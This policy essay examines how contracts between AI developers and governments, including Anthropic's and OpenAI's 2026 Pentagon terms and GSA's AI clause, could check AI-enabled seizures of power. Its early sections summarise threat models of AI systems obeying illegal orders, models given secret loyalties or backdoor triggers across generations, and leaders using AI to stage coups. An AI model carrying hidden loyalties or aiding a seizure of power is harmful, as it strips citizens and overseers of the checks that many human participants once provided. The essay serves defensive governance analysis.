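# Contract terms between AI developers and governments as a check on concentrated power over frontier AI

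## How a contract could limit power over frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, train these models, and governments that want to use them mostly buy from these companies. The contract sets out what the state customer (the government body that buys or uses the model) may do with the model, whose computers it runs on, who is responsible for its safeguards and how either side can end the agreement. Few US statutes address these matters directly. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

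Such contracts also affect who holds power. Large undertakings, lawful or not, have always needed the agreement of many people, but someone who controls enough capable AI may need far fewer people to agree.

### The check that AI could remove

Heads of government rely on civil servants to carry out their policies and on soldiers and police to enforce them, and any of these people can refuse an order, delay it or report it. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Bureaucracy limits a leader even when nobody objects, because large organisations are slow and many instructions get lost as they pass down the ranks.

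Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that company leaders have depended on boards and senior executives, much as heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. On that definition, a leader gains power whenever other people lose the ability to block what the leader wants.

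*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen if AI systems took over these people's work. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI to do what once needed many people's cooperation. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are most likely to attempt one, and it describes three risk factors.

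The most visible risk is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. Leaders want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, a crisis leaves less time for scrutiny, and correct behaviour is hard to specify when authorities disagree about what is legal.

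AI systems could also have secret loyalties, most likely to the chief executive of a developer that has handed most of its research to AI. The executive could tell the systems doing the research to make the next generation of models covertly loyal to him or her. That generation would do the same to its successor, until a compromised model reached the armed forces. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, although in April 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. Inspecting a model when the government buys it may be too late, because the tampering could have happened inside the company several generations earlier.

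The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading developer or a government takeover could reduce the number of frontier projects. Within a project, executives could demand unrestricted access citing productivity, and officials could do so citing national security. Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to create. A head of state could ask a private AI adviser how to get compliant systems into the army, and a chief executive with better research tools than the auditors could hide a secret loyalty from them.

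In this argument, Forethought had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which was well beyond the systems of April 2025. The systems' loyalties also matter most once governments and armies depend on them. The US military has since moved some way towards such dependence. Tillipman cites Washington Post reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, proposed targets in the 2026 campaign in Iran and that commanders had come to rely on it heavily. People still have to act on those proposals, so this is evidence that the military relies on a supplier, but not yet that soldiers are becoming unnecessary. However, a coup would not require complete automation. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

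### What Forethought asks of contracts

Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into the terms of service in government contracts and into the model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and that the developer trains the model to follow. It also recommends that governments use procurement to require precautions from developers. Some of the candidate rules would require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert secret loyalties. Others would require that several independent projects supply military AI and that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

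Forethought also wants contracts to give both parties real bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous projects or deployments. It calls this approach particularly promising because contracts are relatively easy to put in place and could address a significant share of the risk.

A leader determined to seize power would not respect a purchasing agreement. Forethought's two main replies to this objection are that a government cannot change the terms of service on its own, and that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who act only when they see a clear opening, so a modest obstacle could deter them.

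The reply about altering terms needs qualifying after the events of 2026. Tillipman explains that the US government, unlike most customers, can direct changes under its ordinary contracts. It can also end a contract when the supplier has not breached it, a right called termination for convenience, and it can press for new terms. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed the department to add an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, to its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, which can shut it out of government work. The government could punish the refusal and buy from another supplier without rewriting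 a signed agreement over Anthropic's objection.

Legality is a weak standard in any case. Forethought observes that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting secret loyalties, may not be illegal, in which case a clause that permits every lawful use would not prohibit them. In its later article, Forethought also acknowledges that companies are poorly placed to police government use, partly because contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer keeps no record of what users asked or what the model answered. Without those records, a developer may never learn that it has grounds to object, even if the contract gives it the right to.

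The remaining case for contracts is narrower. A contract term can slow misuse or force an official to ask for something openly. This helps most against opportunists, and less against a leader who is already willing to have a public dispute.

### Four actors, and limits that move power between them

The terms "the government" and "the company", often used in discussing these contracts, each cover at least two actors. A head of government may want AI systems that put obeying the office ahead of obeying the law. An agency or a commander may have legitimate access to a model but use it outside their remit. A company may gain power over a state that cannot function without its product, and its chief executive may control the company so fully that its rights are in practice the executive's own.

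A contract term that limits an agency may not limit the head of government. After criticism of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI said that the department's intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. The National Security Agency, for example, could not simply start using the model, but a president who wanted the agency to have it would only need to get a new agreement signed.

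The same gap exists on the supplier's side. Many of the protections that developers describe depend on the safety stack, the safeguards in and around a model, including trained refusals, monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). Some also depend on cloud-only deployment, in which the developer runs the model in data centres and does not install it on the buyer's devices or weapons. Both let the company stop permitted uses as well as forbidden ones, and the decision may fall to its chief executive unless the company's governance provides otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the amendments to the Pentagon agreement by posting an internal memo on social media.

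Use restrictions, which forbid the buyer certain uses, show the shift of power most plainly. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic's restrictions let a private contractor decide which lawful operations were off-limits, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted a version of that concern. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found the department's security concern reasonable because Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that another court had struck down a parallel supply chain risk designation in August and that Anthropic has challenged the September ruling. Critics of government surveillance can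 also dislike leaving these limits to a contractor. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* objects that the most consequential limits on the American government's use of AI are in one private company's contract terms, which no voter approved.

An "any lawful use" clause moves the decision about which uses are allowed from the company to the government. Tillipman notes that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of the law at the moment of use.

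Competition between suppliers has a similar double effect. It protects the state from vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier because switching is too slow or expensive), but it also lets an administration pass over any developer that insists on limits. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

### How the US government buys AI

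How the government buys AI partly determines whether a developer can impose any limits. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* describes five common purchasing routes. Four fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchasing, or rest on contracts made under it.

The most common contracting route is commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which treats an AI model like any other software on the market. The government accepts the seller's customary terms, including its acceptable use policy. It may ask for wider rights, but the seller need not agree and will often want something in return. A developer that sells this way therefore does not have to negotiate for its use restrictions. The government gives up a good deal in exchange for speed. According to the Yale Journal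 on Regulation, Part 12 is badly suited to compelling disclosure about a model's training data, weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or audit logs, because it treats the government as just another customer.

Many agencies acquire AI such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini as an upgrade to an office software licence they already hold, and the terms of that licence govern the new model. An agency that wanted different terms for the AI would have to renegotiate the whole agreement, so the commercial defaults usually remain in place.

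A third route is through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates master contracts that other agencies order from. Those agencies inherit GSA's terms and have little authority to change them, so GSA's drafting is unusually important. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a clause GSA proposed in March 2026 that would include an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and would take precedence over conflicting commercial terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from that licence in its June draft.

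The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases of large language models that will handle government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must provide means of human oversight and an audit trail, report material violations within 72 hours of learning of them, and refrain from training models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. They also keep ownership of their models. The government may suspend use of a model at any time, a power that FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes is broader than the one in the June draft. The clause is for now a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that works as policy until GSA makes it a formal rule or rescinds it. Because the executive branch can withdraw the clause, it is a fragile limit on executive power.

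Part 15 of the FAR covers negotiated procurements and gives agencies the most freedom of any part of the FAR to write their own terms on usage, data, transparency and governance. It is the natural route for a purchase with serious consequences. Agencies tend to avoid it for AI because it is slow, and the Pentagon's leadership has favoured quick commercial purchases.

The Pentagon has instead made heavy use of other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR and are mostly used for research and prototypes. Their terms are largely negotiable, so a developer can add restrictions and an agency can obtain broad rights. The parties can even negotiate the procedure for disputes, so the remedy for a broken promise may be strong or almost nonexistent.

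Resale through an integrator complicates use restrictions. An integrator is a firm that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the government, as Palantir did with Claude in its Maven Smart System. The government has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate one with the developer. A use restriction in the developer's own agreement with the Pentagon may not apply to the integrator's product unless the other contracts include the same limit.

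A contract can give integrators duties they have no power to perform. Baker Botts, writing about the March draft of the GSA clause, gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it bought the model under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. The final clause softened some of these duties, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may still be held responsible for models they do not control, and may have to rely on the developer to tell them about changes and security incidents.

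### The Pentagon agreements of July 2025

The later disputes centred on other transaction agreements for prototypes. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, although OpenAI had received its award the month before (Breaking Defense, 2025). CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows" across a variety of mission areas. In these workflows, a model carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

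The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million with each company, but its first commitments were far smaller. Award notices from the Department of War, a secondary name for the Department of Defense, show that the office obligated $1,999,998 to Google at the time of award, about one per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal awards, lists the same sum for Anthropic, with an agreement running from July 2025 to July 2027. The official notices name a firm called AIQ Phase LLC where CDAO's announcement names xAI.

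The text of the agreements became partly public only after a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the developers briefings on missions and threats, test data and its plans for adopting AI, and the developers would comment on those plans and forecast the risks of future models.

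This exchange may matter as much to the balance of power as any restriction on use, because it gives each supplier a say in its customer's strategy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that having companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has a reason to ask developers, since they know their next models before anyone else does, but it would be more reassuring if someone independent checked their forecasts.

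Anthropic's models were also reaching the military through Palantir. Anthropic said when it announced its award that Palantir had already integrated Claude into work on classified networks, so the Pentagon was using one developer's model under at least two sets of terms. Amendments to the 2025 agreements added deliverables, which the government has redacted. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms for a follow-on agreement covering classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, on 1 May 2026.

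The terms in dispute there are only a few of the kinds such a contract could include. The table lists each kind, the actor it mainly restrains, and the actor it may strengthen.

| Contract term | Mainly restrains | May strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | Head of government; agency or commander | The company, which can refuse |
| "Any lawful use" clause | The company and its chief executive | The government, as interpreter of the law |
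| Cloud-only deployment and a developer-run safety stack | Agency or commander | The company and its chief executive |
| Shared access to the strongest models | Anyone who would otherwise have sole access | The bodies that gain access |
| Several suppliers and a right to switch | The company | A head of government looking for the most compliant supplier |
| Limits on the supplier's own influence | The company and its chief executive | The agency that vets the supplier |
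| Logs, audits and outside disclosure | All four actors | Legislatures, courts and auditors |
| Termination and other remedies | The side that breaks the terms | The side that can better do without the other |

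## Clauses that limit what a government may do with a model

A contract can forbid a government to use a model in certain ways, even if the law permits them. It can instead forbid only uses that existing law and policy already restrict, or allow any lawful use without exception. All three designs exclude plainly illegal uses. Their effects differ when the law allows something the developer objects to, or when the government can change a rule or how it interprets that rule.

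In early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's leadership each backed a different design for clauses on government use. The customer was the same and the models were similar, so much of the difference in what each design could achieve comes from the wording.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) on 26 February 2026, the day before a Pentagon deadline. He wrote that the department already used Claude extensively, for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he wanted the contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic's earlier contracts had.

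Amodei gave two reasons for having exceptions. Some uses of AI can undermine democratic values, and some go beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably. A clause that bars mass surveillance on principle has no natural end date. The concern about reliability fits autonomous weapons better, so a clause restricting them could lapse once a system passes tests that both sides have agreed on. The contract could name the tests and who runs them.

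A free-standing prohibition still applies when the law changes. If Congress authorised a new surveillance programme, or government lawyers decided that an old one was legal, the government still could not use the model for it. But the contract must supply its own definitions. "Mass" could mean a whole population, everyone at one demonstration or a list of ten thousand names. "Fully autonomous" might not cover a weapon whose operator has three seconds to cancel each strike. "Domestic" is also difficult to define, because Amodei supported lawful counterintelligence, and much of that work concerns people inside the United States.

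Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decision-making.

A contract can define an exception by category in advance, so that the developer does not have to approve individual missions. This separation is harder to maintain once the contract is in force, because somebody has to decide whether a particular request falls within the category. If the company decides, it is judging an operation, and if the agency decides, the exception depends on the agency's good faith. The contract could give the question to a small panel with security clearances and a short deadline, which would at least settle in advance who decides.

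The two sides did not reach that stage. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

### OpenAI's limits and their conditions

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines alongside the contract language the company considers relevant. In each case the contract forbids less than the red line does.

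| OpenAI's red line | What the February text forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, consistent with listed legal authorities | Monitoring under some constraint; information that anyone can buy |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
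| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |

OpenAI's contract begins by permitting use for "all lawful purposes", and each prohibition that follows applies only where a rule outside the contract also restricts the use. For weapons, the most important of these rules is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and requires senior officials to review some systems, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. If no rule outside the contract requires human control of a particular weapon, OpenAI's prohibition does not cover it.

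The contract also cites the directive's requirement to verify, validate and test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This requirement helps protect against unreliable weapons, but it offers little protection against someone who intends to misuse a reliable one.

OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under this deal, mainly because such weapons would need a model running on the device itself and the agreement covers only cloud deployment. The hosting term therefore provides much of the protection that readers might expect from the use restriction.

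The rule on high-stakes decisions has a different weakness. An official can arguably give the human approval the contract requires by signing off on a model's list of a thousand names without reading it. Human approval checks power only if the person giving it can refuse, and the contract text does not address whether they can.

On surveillance, the February text requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, the National Security Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It also lists Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies and can be amended by a president without Congress. The text bars "unconstrained" monitoring, but almost any official programme operates under some internal rules, so an agency could nearly always argue that its monitoring was constrained.

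### What the March additions changed

OpenAI and the department added two sentences on 2 March. One provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other states that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

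The new wording is much stronger than the February text, and in one respect it goes further than Anthropic's exception. It omits the words "mass" and "unconstrained", so it can protect one person as well as a whole population. Its exact strength depends on a few phrases.

Limits that use the words "intentionally" or "deliberate" do not cover surveillance that an agency can describe as incidental. For example, an analyst looking for foreign agents might search the movements of every phone near a naval base, where most of the phones belong to Americans. The analyst would have intended to run the search but could say that its purpose was never to track Americans. To show a breach, the developer would need evidence of the agency's intent, most of which would be inside the agency. A contract could reduce the problem by forbidding surveillance that the agency knows, or ought to know, will mainly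 affect people in the country.

"Consistent with applicable laws" can be read in two ways. If it means only that the prohibition respects existing law, the contract bans all deliberate domestic surveillance. If it means that the prohibition goes no further than existing law, the contract still permits lawful surveillance and the sentence adds little.

The sentence about purchased data supports the broader reading. Courts generally try to give every term in a contract some effect, and there would have been little point in mentioning purchases if the prohibition covered only illegal surveillance and buying the data were legal. An agency could answer that the sentence begins "for the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to clarify an obligation, not enlarge it. The broader reading seems better, but OpenAI could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "even where the law would permit it".

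OpenAI wrote that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use does not include it. This explanation treats the prohibition as a restatement of the law. If the department later came to believe that some form of mass surveillance was legal, it could cite OpenAI's explanation to argue for the narrower reading of the prohibition.

The additions also protect a limited group, "U.S. persons", which in American surveillance law mainly means citizens and permanent residents, along with many American companies and associations. A foreign student or a worker on a temporary visa may live in the country for years without qualifying. OpenAI's account of the talks includes an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies will not use the service, but the two sentences it quotes do not, so the assurance's contractual force is less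 clear.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law in place

A contractual limit defined by reference to the law is weak because the government may change the law. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its systems must meet the current standards even if those rules are later loosened. The passages it published only partly support this claim.

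The clauses attach a date only to Directive 3000.09, citing the version of 25 January 2023, and only in the sentence about testing. The rule on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both many times, and nobody would read the contract as bringing back the 1978 text. "Applicable" law most naturally means the law that applies when somebody uses the model.

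Department policy was already under revision when OpenAI signed. The Department of War (2026) had issued its AI strategy on 9 January, in the memorandum that ordered "any lawful use" language. Hegseth also told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. A new "Barrier Removal Board" was given authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. OpenAI's weapons clause relies on a directive, which is not a statute, so officials could in principle relax the directive without asking Congress or OpenAI.

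OpenAI's claim would have been much safer if the contract had also stated that each listed authority applies as it stood on the date of signature, and that later changes count only if they add protection. Even then, government lawyers can interpret an unchanged statute more permissively later.

### From a Pentagon memo to a clause for other agencies

The January memorandum takes the opposite approach to Anthropic's. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause so that the department would have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that military AI would need to meet only the legal standard that applies to the use of force in general, not a higher one for machines.

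This design is practical because it is short and the same for every supplier, and commanders don't have to wonder whether a company will object halfway through an operation. It also excludes illegal uses, at least on paper. But it adds no limits beyond those the government already has, and it lets the government interpret them.

A week after OpenAI's deal, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) used similar wording. This March draft of clause GSAR 552.239-7001 included a licence "for any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts argued that the draft turned the Pentagon's demand on one vendor into a standard term for every AI vendor. Firms on GSA's main schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

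The draft went further than the Pentagon's phrase by prohibiting an AI system from refusing a task because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company supplying the model. It specified that no one had to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. A developer would apparently have had to stop applying usage policies or external filters to government users, but refusals trained into the model might have been allowed to remain. The boundary is unclear, because a developer's policies also determine what it trains a model to refuse.

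The draft let the two parties revise the licence paragraph in an individual order, so a willing agency could have agreed to restrictions such as Anthropic's. The "any lawful" licence was therefore a default, although a developer would have had to negotiate a change to it in each order.

GSA withdrew the licence in its 17 June revision. Crowell & Moring reports that the new version limited use to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the revision also dropped the rule against policy-based refusals. However, Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the obligations that remained. Pullin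 and her colleagues' account is probably more reliable because they compare the two drafts provision by provision and cite the paragraph that changed.

The June wording restricts use by tying the licence to a scope of work, so it allows only the uses that the order describes, whereas the other designs allow every use that the contract does not exclude. GSA made the change after criticism from industry, and its purpose may have been mainly commercial. It would still restrain an official who wanted to use a model bought for processing benefit claims to investigate critics, because the official would need a new or amended order, with another person's signature. But the agency writes the scope and could describe it broadly from the start. The June draft also dropped the parties' freedom to revise the clause order by order, so any adjustment would have needed the contracting officer's written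 authorisation.

The final clause, which GSA issued on 28 September, still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The override would defeat most developer policies if the clause also grants the agency a broad licence, but would leave many in place if the licence is narrow. For example, a usage policy against surveillance conflicts with the clause only if the clause, or the order it belongs to, entitles the agency to use the model for surveillance.

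Officials could also use neutrality rules to put pressure on refusals. The final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label content ideological to justify not working with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than the drafts, but still left some room for an official to coerce a vendor.

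The Pentagon has adopted related terms. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about an apparently biased output. Neither set of rules directly addresses permitted uses, but a hostile official could call a model's refusal to profile demonstrators ideological, and the developer would then have to defend the refusal.

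GSA's clause covers GSA's own contracting, so it does not replace the January instruction for agreements that the Pentagon negotiates itself. Under that instruction, the Pentagon began negotiating the May 2026 classified-network agreements with "any lawful use" as its opening position. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company. Unless other companies accepted equivalent limits, OpenAI's restrictions protect people only when the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models.

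### Bought location data under each wording

Suppose an agency buys a year of phone location records from a data broker. The records cover several million devices and contain no names. The agency asks a model to work out where each device is overnight, match the device to a person, and list everyone who attended certain demonstrations, with their likely political views and closest contacts. Investigators could always do this for a few suspects, but a capable model would let a small team do it for a whole city.

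The contract's wording matters because the law on buying location records from brokers is uncertain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company, but it did not decide whether an agency needs one to buy similar records from a broker.

| Wording | Does it forbid the profiling? | The agency's best argument |
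|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exception | Yes, if this is "mass domestic surveillance" | The project is lawful counterintelligence |
| OpenAI, February text | Probably not | Data on open sale is not "private information", and internal rules constrain the monitoring |
| OpenAI, with the March additions | Yes, on the better reading | The targets are foreign agents, so any tracking of Americans is not deliberate |
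| "Any lawful use" | Only if the profiling is illegal | No court has ruled against such purchases |
| GSA, March draft | Only if the profiling is illegal, and the model may not refuse on policy grounds | The same |
| GSA, June draft | Yes, unless the order's scope covers it | The order includes "data analysis" |

OpenAI's March additions work well in this example because they explicitly mention purchased data. If the agency instead profiled only foreign students, the additions might not protect them, but Anthropic's exception might, because the surveillance would still take place within the country. If the agency profiled only 300 protest organisers, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the surveillance was "mass", while OpenAI's wording would still cover each organiser who is a US person.

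Surveillance of a small group matters more for concentrated power than surveillance of a whole population, because somebody who wants to seize a government may need to find only a few hundred people, while intimidating a population may require watching millions.

### An order to detain legislators or annul an election

A president might order the army to detain opposition legislators before a vote, and officers might ask a model to locate the legislators, assign units, plan routes and draft a public justification. Anthropic's two exceptions would probably not apply, because locating a few hundred politicians is not mass surveillance and soldiers making arrests are not autonomous weapons.

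OpenAI's March additions would cover the first task, since locating the legislators is deliberate tracking of US persons. For the remaining tasks, the contract relies on existing law. It bars domestic law enforcement except as permitted by "the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act generally keeps the army out of civilian policing, but the Insurrection Act allows a president to deploy troops at home in some emergencies, largely on the president's own judgement. The Constitution protects members of Congress from arrest while they attend its sessions, except in cases of treason, felony and breach of the peace. A president planning such an operation would presumably accuse them of one of these. The rule on human approval would not prevent the operation either, because a human gave the order.

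The operation would very probably be illegal, and an "any lawful use" clause would then exclude it, but a court might not rule on its legality until too late. In the South Korean crisis of 2024, legislators voted to lift martial law within hours, but the Constitutional Court did not remove President Yoon Suk Yeol from office until April 2025. If the armed forces had depended on a model under such a clause, the government's own lawyers would have decided that night what was lawful.

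GSA's March draft would have made refusing riskier, because the developer would have had to show that the refusal followed from law rather than from its discretionary policies. The June licence would stop a benefits agency from lending its model to the operation, but it would do little to stop the army from using a model it had bought for planning troop movements, because the task would look like ordinary work.

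No federal law gives a president the power to annul an election, so that use seems easier to exclude, but an order would rarely mention annulment. Officials might instead ask the model to search voter rolls for anomalies, draft a warrant for voting machines, and write a legal case for delaying certification until an inquiry ends. Each of these requests can be legitimate, and none of the published wordings specifies when they become an attempt to keep somebody in power.

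### Drafting a clause against seizures of power

A contract could address the danger directly with a clause such as: "No one may use the system to stop a legislature, court or election authority from carrying out its constitutional functions, or to keep anyone in office beyond their lawful term, whoever gives the order." The words "whoever gives the order" matter because the person most able to attempt a coup may be at the top of the chain of command.

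Much would depend on the definitions. The contract should list the protected bodies and include the officials who count votes and certify results, since a coup can succeed without touching the national legislature. It should cover preparation, including finding the targets and planning the deployment, as well as the final act. It should also cover secret loyalties, a concern Forethought has raised, because somebody could alter a military AI system months before using it.

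The clause also needs to set out whose knowledge counts and what standard applies. When a customer asks a model for a battalion's quickest route into the capital, the customer can tell whether the battalion is coming to protect the legislature or to close it, but the request doesn't show which. The duty should therefore fall on the customer as a whole, so that splitting a plan into innocent-looking requests is no defence. "Intentionally" would be a poor standard, because officials who took part could say they believed they were preventing fraud. "Knows or has good reason to believe" would be harder to evade.

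Somebody must also decide disputed cases, and a legal opinion from the executive should not settle them. The contract could require a court order, or the consent of the body whose work is at stake. The contract should refer to the constitution in force when it is signed, and accept later changes only if they followed the normal amendment procedure. Otherwise a leader could extend the presidential term by decree and still be within the "lawful term".

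A government would probably accept a clause against coups more easily than Anthropic's exceptions. The surveillance exception may remove powers that the government legally has, which was the Pentagon's complaint. A well-drafted clause against coups removes no legal powers, so it should be compatible even with a policy of "any lawful use". An administration that refused to sign it would reveal something about its intentions, or at least have to explain its refusal.

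The serious objection is that legitimate emergency action can look like a seizure of power. New York stopped its primary election on 11 September 2001 and held it two weeks later. North Carolina's election board ordered a new congressional election in 2019 after finding evidence of ballot fraud. Police sometimes have good reason to arrest a legislator, and troops may need to clear a parliament building during an attack. A clause that blocked AI assistance in all these cases would be bad, and officials would soon learn to work around it.

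Requiring the system to get confirmation for a sensitive request would often be safer than requiring it to refuse outright. The system could pause until a judge or a designated officer of the affected body approved the request. This would suit a planned arrest or a postponed election, where a delay of several hours is tolerable. An attack in progress needs an exception for protecting life, and someone trying to seize power would certainly invoke it. The contract could limit the exception to 24 hours and require immediate notice to the legislature, whose members are best placed to object.

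A mistaken refusal also does more harm the more a government relies on the model. While soldiers and officials can still do the work themselves, a wrongly refused request delays them. If AI systems replace most of those people, the same refusal could leave the government unable to respond to a real emergency.

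## Earlier contracts that restricted how a state could use what it bought

Sellers in the arms trade have limited how buyers use weapons for decades, though the Pentagon argued in 2026 that a supplier should not tell the armed forces how to use what they buy. The United States requires foreign buyers of its weapons to accept limits on their use, and Switzerland has required buyers to ask permission before passing Swiss weapons on. In both cases the seller setting the limits is a state. Two cases from Israel are closer to an AI developer's position because the sellers were companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) providing cloud computing.

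### Use limits in American arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act, the main US law on selling weapons abroad, requires a buyer to agree to use a weapon only for the purposes for which the United States supplied it, unless the president consents to another use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* lists the permitted purposes, including internal security, legitimate self-defence and collective action consistent with the UN Charter.

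The list works like the scope of work in GSA's June draft. But it is broad, and the act does not define "internal security" or "legitimate self-defense". A ruler who turned American weapons on domestic opponents could claim to be using them for internal security, so the limit offers little protection against a seizure of power.

The act also requires sale agreements made since November 1999 to reserve a US right to verify credible reports of misuse. Government-to-government contracts must let the United States cancel or suspend a sale in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it. This second right resembles termination for convenience, except that the seller holds it.

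If the president or Congress finds a "substantial violation", the buyer loses further sales and deliveries. The president can waive much of this penalty on security grounds unless Congress has passed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congressional Research Service (2020) describes a separate power to make up to $750 million of sales a year regardless of the act's provisions. The limits therefore depend heavily on the seller's head of government.

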